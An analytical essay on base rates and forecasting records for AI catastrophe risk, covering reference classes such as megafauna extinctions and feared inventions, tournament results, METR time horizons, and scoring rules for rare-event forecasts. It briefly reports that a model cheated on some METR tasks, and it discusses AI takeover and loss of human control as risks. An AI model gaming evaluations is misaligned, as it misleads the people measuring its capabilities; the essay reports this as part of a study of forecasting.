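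These figures cover every cause, so they are not estimates for AI. Someone who thinks AI is harmless could accept them. All 11 events were wars, famines or epidemics, and no new technology has directly caused a catastrophe on that scale.

Within this class, the rate also depends on the period. Steinhardt's full list has 17 events of the larger kind. If they all fell within the past 2,000 years, the rate would be about 0.85 percent a year and the chance over 75 years about 47 percent. He suspects the older rate is lower mainly because historians know less about early disasters. But catastrophes have also become much rarer since about 1960, and a forecaster who thinks better farming and peace between the great powers will last should use a rate lower than 2 percent.

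Steinhardt looked for what these disasters had in common and compared AI with them. To do worldwide harm, something has to start out very large, as a change in climate does, or be able to spread, as a virus or an army does. AI can copy itself, adapt quickly and work in coordinated groups, which few earlier technologies could. He lowered his estimate because other technologies had not caused such disasters and because AI might help against famine. He added 10 percentage points for AI to a base rate of 5 percent for a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity within 25 years. The 5 percent comes from his data, while the 10 points are his judgment of how much those features add to the risk.

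### Mammoths, asteroids and feared inventions

A more direct attempt is Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), which collects base rates for human extinction caused by superhuman AI. These are his figures for a 50-year period:

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species faced with a more capable newcomer | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that might have seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
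| Products with serious defects | Almost 0 | 59% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

Some of these comparisons are very loose. The 59 percent is the share of car models recalled within 50 years of production, and a recall is far less serious than human extinction. The figures for existing AI come from fitting curves to a few dozen fatal incidents at most, and none of the curves passed a test of fit. Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the species class, then to the known extinction threats, and far less to the rest. Overall, he estimated the risk of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with an average of 0.03 to 4 percent.

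The highest figures in the species class come from megafauna, large animals such as mammoths and giant sloths. About half of those species died out after humans reached their part of the world. If the class is great apes instead of humans, it has eight species, and the other seven haven't wiped out anything as far as anyone knows. The figure is then half divided by eight, or about 6 percent. If the class is primates, it has about 450 species and the figure is 0.1 percent. The three calculations use the same fossils, but their answers differ by up to a factor of 450.

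The extinctions also took thousands of years. To estimate a 50-year risk from them, Freitas-Groff considered that AI might do as much computing in its first 50 years as humans had done up to the time of the extinctions. He also considered that AI might affect the world no faster than a new animal does, which would make the 50-year risk close to zero. Humans may also be only partly responsible for the extinctions, since Steinhardt read the research as showing that a changing climate contributed in many places and caused most of the extinctions in Eurasia.

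One reader thought the other human species that *Homo sapiens* met, such as the Neanderthals, would be a better comparison for humans facing AI, because AI might compete with us for the same things. Freitas-Groff replied that perhaps one of about 18 had died out because of us, and that climate seemed a more likely cause for most of the others. That would be about 6 percent, close to his average for species in general, but he thought the evidence was too unclear to include.

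The class of feared inventions is the one that sceptics usually have in mind. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of inventions and picked out those for which he could imagine a story ending in something like extinction. None of them did end that way, so he used a standard formula for estimating a rate from n trials without a single event:

1 / (2n + 2)

With nine inventions, the estimate is 1/20, or 5 percent. His different ways of counting gave between about 7 and 81 inventions, which produces the range of 6.3 to 0.6 percent. A sceptic who adds another hundred harmless scares can lower the estimate to about 0.3 percent. Someone who thinks only nuclear weapons and engineered viruses were ever serious candidates gets 1/6, or 17 percent.

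The formula also depends on what one assumes before seeing any inventions. It uses the Jeffreys prior, which favours rates near zero or one. If one treats every rate as equally likely, the formula becomes 1/(n + 2), and nine inventions give 9 percent instead of 5. The record provides little evidence for choosing between these assumptions. If each of the nine inventions had had a 40 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have survived all nine about 1 percent of the time, and only a surviving humanity could have counted them. Freitas-Groff thinks 5 percent is probably too high, because it ignores everything else we know, including how long humans have been around.

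### Averaging over the classes

The gap between 0.03 and 4 percent in Freitas-Groff's overall average comes from two ways of averaging the same estimates. Suppose there are two classes with equal weight, one giving 10 percent and the other 0.001 percent. The ordinary average is about 5 percent. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root, is 0.1 percent. (He applied it to odds, which makes little difference for small probabilities.)

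The ordinary average is right for someone who thinks one of the classes is a good guide but doesn't know which. The chance of disaster is then the sum of each class's rate multiplied by the chance that the class is the good guide. The geometric mean makes more sense if every class gives a rough estimate of the same underlying risk, too high or too low by its own unknown factor. The first description seems closer to the dispute about AI, where people disagree about whether it resembles a new species or just another invention.

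On that description, the classes with low rates barely affect the estimate. If someone divides all the weight between animal species and known extinction threats, the estimate is almost exactly the weight on species times 6.7 percent. Half the weight on species gives about 3.3 percent, and a tenth gives 0.7 percent. A much lower figure requires putting almost no weight on species or rejecting the 6.7 percent.

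Freitas-Groff also estimated how much of the resources now available to people a superhuman AI might come to control. The classes he compared it with included governments and companies, which in a sense are more intelligent than any of their members. His estimates ranged from 5 to 60 percent, with an average of 16 to 26 percent, far above the risk of extinction. These figures are mostly shares of resources rather than probabilities, and an AI could control resources on people's behalf. Still, it matters which disaster a forecaster means, because Freitas-Groff's extinction figures would not count permanent loss of human control, which he suggests could be ten times as likely.

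His headline gives the risk by 2070, but the rates in the table cover the first 50 years of superhuman AI. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance that such AI never arrives should halve those rates.

### Normal technology

Many sceptics would leave animals out of the comparison. In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* grouped AI with electricity, the car and the internet. Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) treats whether AI is normal in this sense as the fundamental question. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, explicitly connects that question to base rates. The great inventions of the past two centuries did not lead to mass unemployment or unstable societies, but this record is much less reassuring if AI is unlike any other technology. ITIF argues that the evidence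 doesn't support calling AI unique.

Even if AI is a normal technology, the historical record of harm depends on which technologies and which harms one counts. Manheim (2026), in *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, looks at the two largest technological revolutions, in agriculture and industry, and points out that such changes can do immense harm for generations before the benefits arrive. Someone can therefore class AI with the steam engine and still expect several bad decades. These precedents offer little support for a forecast of extinction, and they don't support a forecast of a comfortable transition.

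AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the class because AI, unlike electricity, could improve itself. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, expects this to begin within two to ten years and continue in a loop until AI can do things that are impossible according to the normal-technology argument. The history of electricity is a poor guide to what follows if the group is right about the loop, but it may be a fairly good one if the group is wrong. Both sides are therefore choosing a class based on a forecast they have already made about how AI will develop, so the class can't serve as independent evidence for that forecast.

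### When does a comparison count as a base rate?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long complained about "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the reference class that suits it and refuses to discuss any other. He proposed that if a new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, the comparison is only an analogy, and the evidence for the outside view doesn't apply to it. The experiments that support the outside view involve tasks like predicting when people will finish their Christmas shopping from when they finished in earlier years. Kahneman's textbook project passes this test easily because his team was similar to other curriculum teams.

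Yudkowsky applied the rule to an argument he attributed to Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In Yudkowsky's summary, the argument was that advanced AI would probably be a tool for giving advice, like Google Maps, because technology tends to develop that way. Yudkowsky replied that a strong AI would differ far more from Google Maps than Google Maps differs from the restaurant guide Yelp.

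Critics saw that such a rule could exempt any case its user cared about, since every new thing differs from the old ones in some way. One pointed out that Yudkowsky's definition of reference class tennis assumed its players were wrong, so it could hardly be used to show that they were. Another said that base rates and analogies differ only in degree. Even expecting this year's shopping to go like last year's means judging that nothing important has changed.

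The rule also needs a way to measure difference. AI and viruses are made of very different things, but both can copy themselves, and if that is what makes things dangerous, AI is more like a virus than a nuclear bomb is. The rule also becomes easier to satisfy as the class becomes more varied. AI may differ from bombs, nanotechnology and engineered germs no more than they differ from one another, but a class that varied isn't a very good guide to any of its members.

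If both sides have to follow Yudkowsky's rule, it usefully limits them to arguing about causes, because neither side has a base rate. Worried writers often say that humans may come to depend on AI as gorillas now depend on humans. But a computer program differs from a human being at least as much as it differs from earlier inventions, and humans are the only species that has ever caused extinctions on this scale. Anyone who uses the rule to exclude comparisons with past inventions that people feared must also exclude the comparison with gorillas.

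Defenders of the outside view said that it had worked for forecasts over decades as well as for shopping. People thought that growth would end when coal ran short in the 1890s and again when food seemed scarce in the 1960s. A forecaster using other 20-year periods since 1800 would have expected the economy to keep growing at 2 or 3 percent a year, and it did. Yudkowsky answered that a forecaster who trusted only precedent would have missed nuclear weapons, powered flight and the internet. His opponent replied that none of these had changed the long-run rate of growth. Both were right about the quantities they chose, because past growth was a good guide to future growth but a poor one to whether anyone would build nuclear weapons.

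Kokotajlo's solution was to stop using the term "outside view" and name the method each time, whether it is a reference class, an analogy, a trend or deference to experts. If someone says they used a "reference class", people will ask which one and why. Yudkowsky predicted that people would start calling whatever they were already doing "reference class forecasting".

One critic of the proposal defended the looser usage with an example in which a few past cases exposed a weakness in a detailed argument. Some people had argued that AI had just reached the intelligence of an insect, at about the time computers reached the computing power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive when computers matched a human brain. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had also thought, in a 1988 book, that machines had recently reached insect level, and in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom dated the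 same achievement to the 1970s. Clever people have formed this impression several times, decades apart, which is a good reason to distrust it. Three or four cases are too few to give a meaningful statistic, but comparing them revealed a problem that the detailed argument had hidden. This seems to justify using weak comparisons to catch mistakes, though not to estimate probabilities.

### Many classes, and a model to choose them

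Manheim advises using many reference classes, because each comes from a model of how the world works. In 2020 he tried to forecast the price of Tesla shares six months ahead. The price had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90 percent of the previous year, but it now stood at $1,800, so that record was useless. Other car makers were no better as a reference class. If a forecaster treats share prices as a random walk, the useful record is how much they move rather than their past levels, and option prices already contain the market's estimate of that movement. Manheim recalled that by using this estimate he had beaten forecasters who built their own models from past prices.

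For AI, he imagined Hanson choosing the class of supposedly revolutionary technologies that had not yet attracted much investment, and Yudkowsky choosing a sped-up version of the evolution of intelligence. Companies have since invested so heavily in AI that it no longer belongs in the first class.

Readers of *Multitudinous outside views* objected that weighting reference classes is much harder than listing them. One offered $100 to anyone who could solve the weighting problem. Manheim answered that weights were better than nothing, but that in difficult fields he expected combining reference classes with a causal understanding to work better than searching for the perfect class.

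A disagreement on a forecasting site shows how a forecast can depend on the choice of past cases. The question was whether Ghislaine Maxwell, the associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, would still be alive on 1 January 2021. One forecaster started from the death rate of 58-year-old American women, about 0.3 percent, and objected that a jump to 10 percent was implausible. Such a jump requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 37. The other replied that the actuarial table was the wrong place to start because hardly any of the risk came from natural causes. Epstein had died in jail in 2019. Maxwell survived, but both forecasters had thought that likely, so the outcome is weak evidence about who had the better starting point.

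### Induction, deduction and guesswork

Narayanan and Kapoor think that comparing AI with past cases, however carefully chosen, cannot produce a usable probability of extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* lists three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, the first of which is induction from past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no set of past cases is a perfect match and that usefulness is a matter of degree. A car insurer's estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on the data used, which is accurate enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to match with past cases. In 2015, a Greek exit from the euro could have been compared with failed negotiations, countries leaving international agreements or forced changes of currency. They consider extinction from AI much harder still because, in their view, we cannot learn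 from extinct animals or the industrial revolution whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The second way to estimate a risk is to deduce it from a theory. Sherlock Holmes once put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds, because he had worked out that the man was hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Asteroid risk can be estimated in a similar way. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level AI system would need, but these estimates rest on shaky assumptions about the brain and don't address loss of control.

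The third way to estimate a risk is a forecaster's own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a good track record doesn't make such guesses reliable, because scoring a person's past forecasts would hardly reveal whether they exaggerate very rare risks. They add that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public.

Nobody has a theory of AI disaster comparable to the physics of asteroids. Past cases still seem to provide some evidence about losing control of AI, though it is poor. The extinction of the megafauna shows that a more capable newcomer can destroy other species without intending to. The other great apes are intelligent and have not done this, so intelligence alone doesn't always have that result.

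The argument also applies to low estimates. Without a usable reference class or a theory, one in a million is as much a guess as one in ten. One reader noticed that the essay still calls restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, and asked how anyone could know this if the risk can't be estimated. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* can't support that claim, because it puts AI in the same class as electricity, which is the kind of comparison they reject in the essay.

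A government that refuses to use a probability estimate still has to decide what to do. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a $1 trillion loss if a disaster were coming. An official who rejects it because the expected benefit is too small is acting as if the probability of disaster were below 0.1 percent, even if she never states one. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. That works when such policies exist, but restricting the open release of AI models looks sensible at high estimates of the risk and wasteful at low ones.

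Another reader raised the problem that AI has no obvious baseline without precautions, because companies work on making AI do what they want in order to sell it. By contrast, forecasters can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them, and for climate change they have at least a clear idea of business as usual. The problem applies to every base rate in this dispute, because the feared inventions of the past also came with whatever precautions people took at the time. Their base rate therefore applies to AI handled with similar care, and forecasters who expect more or less care should adjust it.

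### Choosing a class without choosing the answer

A forecaster can guard against reference class tennis by naming the class, and the rule for what belongs in it, before looking up the rate. Nuño Sempere did something like this when he took his 50 technologies from a list that other people had made for another purpose. This is harder with cases like the extinction of the mammoths, where everyone already knows the outcome. In such cases it would help to let someone who disagrees with the forecaster choose half of the classes.

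The next step is to publish the full range of estimates. Freitas-Groff's averages run from 0.005 to 6.7 percent, a factor of more than a thousand, and a reader who sees only one of them will think the evidence is much firmer than it is. He invites others to copy his spreadsheet and change the weights, so that two people who disagree can find out which comparison they disagree about.

Finally, the forecaster should say which features of AI move the estimate away from the base rate, and by how much. The table uses Bayes' rule to show the likelihood ratio needed to reach various probabilities from two of the starting points above.

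| Final probability | Starting from 5% (nine feared inventions) | Starting from 0.0054% (known extinction threats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1/53 | 19 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2,100 |
| 50% | 19 | 19,000 |
| 95% | 361 | 350,000 |

If we start from past feared inventions, someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 percent needs only modest evidence that AI is more dangerous than the others. A sceptic who puts it at 0.1 percent needs evidence that is 53 times as likely if AI is safe as if it is deadly. Past mistaken fears do not provide that evidence, because the starting estimate of 5 percent already accounts for them. If we start from asteroids and similar risks, even an estimate of 0.1 percent needs some justification. An estimate of 95 percent needs an enormous amount of evidence from either starting point.

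Sudden arrival is one of the few features people mention that comes with figures. Humans seem to have wiped out 62 to 80 percent of the megafauna in Australia and the Americas, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11 to 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff puts the difference at four to six times. Applying that multiplier in full to the 5 percent for feared inventions would give 20 to 30 percent. A forecaster who uses it has to argue that AI will arrive as suddenly as hunters did in Australia, and such large jumps have been uncommon in the history of technology.

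## What does the forecasters' record show, and can it tell whose risk estimates to trust?

Past cases are consistent with a risk of AI catastrophe anywhere from a few thousandths of one percent to several percent. Any particular estimate therefore depends mostly on the forecaster's judgment, and one way to decide whose estimate to trust is to check how well each forecaster has predicted other things.

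### The 2022 tournament

The research proposal *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that debates about the distant future tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh clashing claims, and it calls for a new generation of forecasting tournaments. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran one on threats to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, and 89 experts.

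*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion over four months. The rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The reward for arguments gave participants a reason to share useful information, which they would do better to withhold in a contest for accuracy alone.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. They concerned AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Both groups had expected too little of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

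| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' figure for the Olympiad is close to the 8 percent that Paul Christiano had given earlier the same year. Each of the four results favours the experts over the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4. The ratios multiply to about 65, but the combined evidence is much weaker than that because the results are not independent. A forecaster who underestimated how fast companies would improve language models was likely to miss on all four.

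The forecasters who underestimated progress in AI greatly overestimated it in two climate technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 600,000, but the actual amount was about 10,000. So neither group can have had a uniform bias for or against new technology.

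In all six of these comparisons the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) advises anyone who does give weight to estimates of AI existential risk to prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found domain experts less accurate. The similar accuracy of the two groups here undercuts that advice.

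Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. Yet individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules that require no knowledge of the subject, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

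A good score is limited evidence that a forecaster can predict disasters, because someone who predicts "no change" every year will have an excellent record until one happens.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. Taking a median cancels errors in different directions, so it could not help much on the AI questions, where most people had erred in the same direction.

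### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The organisers tested whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the long run. They sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared each group's median estimates of the risks by 2100. The more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. For every long-run risk, the correlation between the estimates and short-run accuracy was close to zero.

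A small relationship could still exist. With 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 would usually not reach statistical significance, even if everyone had answered every question. Luck also makes a score from 38 questions a rough measure of skill, which would make any real correlation look weaker. But neither worried people nor sceptics can use this result to claim that better forecasters agree with them.

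As a group, the superforecasters gave much lower estimates of extinction risk than the AI experts, and they were also further off about AI progress. But someone can misjudge how quickly AI will improve and still be right about how dangerous it is. The superforecasters' errors about progress would be a reason to discount their risk estimates only if there were evidence that people who misjudge AI progress also tend to misjudge its risks, and the tournament found none.

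Another batch of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, while if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.1 to 1. Other questions come closer to measuring harm, such as the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, which both groups expected to be about two.

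### A survey of worried forecasters

The tournament's participants disagreed about AI. A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, tested the forecasts of a mostly worried group. Its 421 participants, recruited largely through the site's newsletter and social media, forecast how AI would change during 2025. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the survey's organisers.

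| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
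| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but the task was easier than the starting scores suggest, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on FrontierMath to 24 percent and on SWE-Bench Verified to 71.7 percent while the survey was open. The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, where some people had not extended the existing trend and others thought AI companies would hesitate to publish scores suggesting their models could hack.

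Revenue was nearly double the median forecast. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure that was months out of date for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, 1.36 times the one people saw. The rest came from underestimating growth. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, but the companies' revenue grew 4.75 times, 1.4 times as much. Multiplying 1.36 by 1.4 gives the whole miss of about 1.9, so the stale figure accounts for roughly half of it.

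Three questions came closer to the subject of danger. OpenAI rates its models' ability to cause harm in several areas, and the survey asked whether each rating would rise in 2025. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for acting autonomously and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score is

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

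which is slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. Three related questions are too few to judge anyone by. Still, a group inclined to exaggerate danger would have erred towards higher ratings, and this one gave too little weight to the rise that concerned biological weapons. The ratings describe what a model could help someone do, though, and not whether anyone came to harm.

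Opinions about the future didn't predict accuracy here either. People who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

The forecasts in the third record have not yet been resolved. They come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, with a sample of the public for comparison. In the spring of 2026, participants forecast the longest 80 percent time horizon that any AI would reach on METR's tasks by the end of the year. This horizon is the length of task at which an AI succeeds 80 percent of the time, and it is much shorter than the 50 percent horizon. The longest on record when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research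 Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Its horizon was already within half an hour of the forecasts for the end of the year, more than seven months later.

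The experts' median almost exactly matches METR's long-run trend, a doubling every seven months, which would raise the figure from 1.5 hours on 20 April to about 3.4 hours at the end of December. Doubling every 3.6 months would raise it to about 7.5 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's update of 20 November found roughly the faster pace, and that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

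Faisal doesn't give the success rate for the working week, but there are three rough ways to estimate the 80 percent horizon. In April the best 50 percent horizon was about 12 hours, eight times the best 80 percent horizon. If the 50 percent horizon is now a 40-hour working week and the ratio hasn't changed, the 80 percent horizon is about 5 hours. The other two estimates come from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares METR-style horizons, extrapolated from a different index of AI capability, with figures that AI companies published about their own work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 16 minutes and 41 times Google's 9 minutes, or about 9 hours and 6 hours.

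All three estimates are well above 3.5 hours, so the panel's medians were very probably too low. If the highest estimate is right, AI has already passed the milestone of 8 hours at 80 percent success. The median expert gave that milestone an even chance of arriving by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

A median forecast should prove too low about half the time, so one underestimate is not a serious failing, but repeated underestimates are more worrying. The 2022 tournament underestimated AI's test scores, the worried forecasters of 2025 underestimated revenue, and individuals with good records have also guessed too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits the January 2026 forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who came third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey. She had expected a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with only a one-in-five chance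 of more than about 40 hours, but by early March she was guessing over 100 hours.

Surveys of AI researchers moved the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two successive surveys, to 2047. Forecasters who can predict which way they will next revise a forecast should revise it now. When a field keeps revising in one direction, its members probably gave too little weight to the evidence they already had.

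The superforecasters have raised their expectations of AI more than the experts have. Both groups on the panel predicted twice, nine months apart, where AI will rank by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity an 8. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters also now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do, with a median of 2047 against 2050 if it arrives this century. In 2022 they had doubted AI's capabilities more than the experts did. Despite their higher expectations, they are no more pessimistic than the experts about harm, since 70 percent of them think AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years will be positive, compared with 58 percent of experts.

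### When the outcome is in dispute

Grading a forecast requires agreement about what happened, and that is becoming harder for AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". In June METR could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 if it counted as success. Cotra's January forecast ranged from 15 hours at her 20th percentile to 40 at her 80th. The model's horizon is below that range if cheating counts as failure and far above it under the other two methods.

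Errors in the human completion times matter less for this purpose. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in them could make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low, which is about as large as the panel's apparent miss. But such an error would have shifted April's 1.5 hours and December's figure by the same proportion, leaving the growth between them unchanged. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

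Naam's more basic objection is that if an AI can do a 9-hour task on METR's scale but only about a 16-minute task in OpenAI's own offices, people who forecast the benchmark correctly have still not forecast how useful the system is. Faisal reports that METR also asked AIs to design evaluations for use in its research, and judged none of the results good enough. The 2025 survey's forecasts of benchmarks were better than its forecasts of AI's effects, which hints at the same problem. Revenue fits Naam's objection less well, since AI turned out to be more valuable to customers than the forecasters expected. A record on benchmarks is evidence about whose benchmark forecasts to trust, but inferring usefulness from benchmarks takes further evidence, and so does inferring danger from usefulness.

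### Scoring estimates of rare disasters

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. The shortage is worse for disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, to show why scores hardly reveal exaggerated estimates of rare risks. Both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that he reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million.

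F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor say each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95 percent chance of the better score under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that a systematic tendency to overestimate rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

A footnote to their essay sketches the calculation, and it is worth redoing in full. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse forecasts score further below it. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. If an event's true probability p is below the floor, F's expected advantage is

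p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

For an event with a true probability of 0.5 percent, this comes to about 0.0015. The average over events below the floor is about ε/4, or 0.0025. Only one event in a hundred falls below the floor, and F and G give identical answers on the rest, so the average advantage over all events is ε²/4, or 0.000025.

Luck is much larger. Even for F, the score on a single event has a variance of 0.25, which means a standard deviation of 0.5, or 20,000 times his average advantage. If each forecaster answers N questions, and they answer different ones, the difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of √(0.5/N). For F to come out ahead 95 percent of the time, his advantage must be 1.645 of these standard deviations:

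N = 1.645² × 0.5 / 0.000025² ≈ 2.2 billion

Narayanan and Kapoor got a hundred million because they kept only the 1/ε⁴ factor and dropped the constants. Including the constants multiplies the answer by about 22, which makes their point look stronger. Under the Brier score, the full calculation gives about 1.9 trillion, close to their figure.

But both numbers depend on giving F and G different questions, and tournaments normally give everybody the same ones. If F and G answer the same questions, they get exactly the same score on 99 percent of them, and the luck on those questions cancels out. What remains is the variance of the difference between their scores, which is also about ε²/4 per question:

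N = 1.645² × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 108,000

About 99 percent of these questions still don't help distinguish them. If the organisers ask only about events with a true probability below 1 percent, the number falls to about 1,100.

| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different ones for each forecaster | 2.2 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| The same ones for both | 108,000 | 80,000 |
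| The same ones, all about events below 1 percent | 1,100 | 800 |

A simple count makes the bottom row easier to believe. If 1,100 events have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 percent, about 5 or 6 of them should happen. G's forecasts imply 11. The test therefore has to distinguish 5 or 6 events from 11, which is difficult but not hopeless. (With so few events, the bell curve behind the figure of 1.645 is only an approximation, and a careful organiser would ask somewhat more questions.)

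The choice of questions matters more than the number of forecasts. An organiser could ask whether each of 190 countries will have a coup in each of the next six years, which makes 1,140 questions, compared with 172 in the whole 2022 tournament. This test is feasible, but it might not be enough, because many of the questions would have probabilities above 1 percent and coups can spread from one country to its neighbours.

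Large exaggerations are easier to detect than G's, because some of the events in the example have probabilities only slightly below his floor. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1 percent were right, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so 300 questions with no events are fair evidence against the forecaster. Fine distinctions at lower probabilities need more questions. With a floor of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the 1,100 questions in the table would become about 11,000.

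"Undetectable" is therefore too strong as a general claim, but it describes existing records well. Even if all 38 resolved questions in the tournament had concerned independent disasters, each with a true probability of 1 percent, there would have been a 68 percent chance that none happened. The absence of disasters therefore couldn't have shown whether 1 percent was right or far too high.

### Penalties for saying too little

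The logarithmic score penalizes the opposite mistake, underestimating a risk, much more heavily. Suppose Ann gives every disaster a 1 percent chance and Ben gives each a one-in-a-million chance. Each time nothing happens, Ben gains about 0.01 points on Ann. If one of the disasters does happen, he loses 9.2 points to her, more than he gains from 900 questions where nothing happens. A forecaster who gives a disaster zero probability gets a score of minus infinity if it happens.

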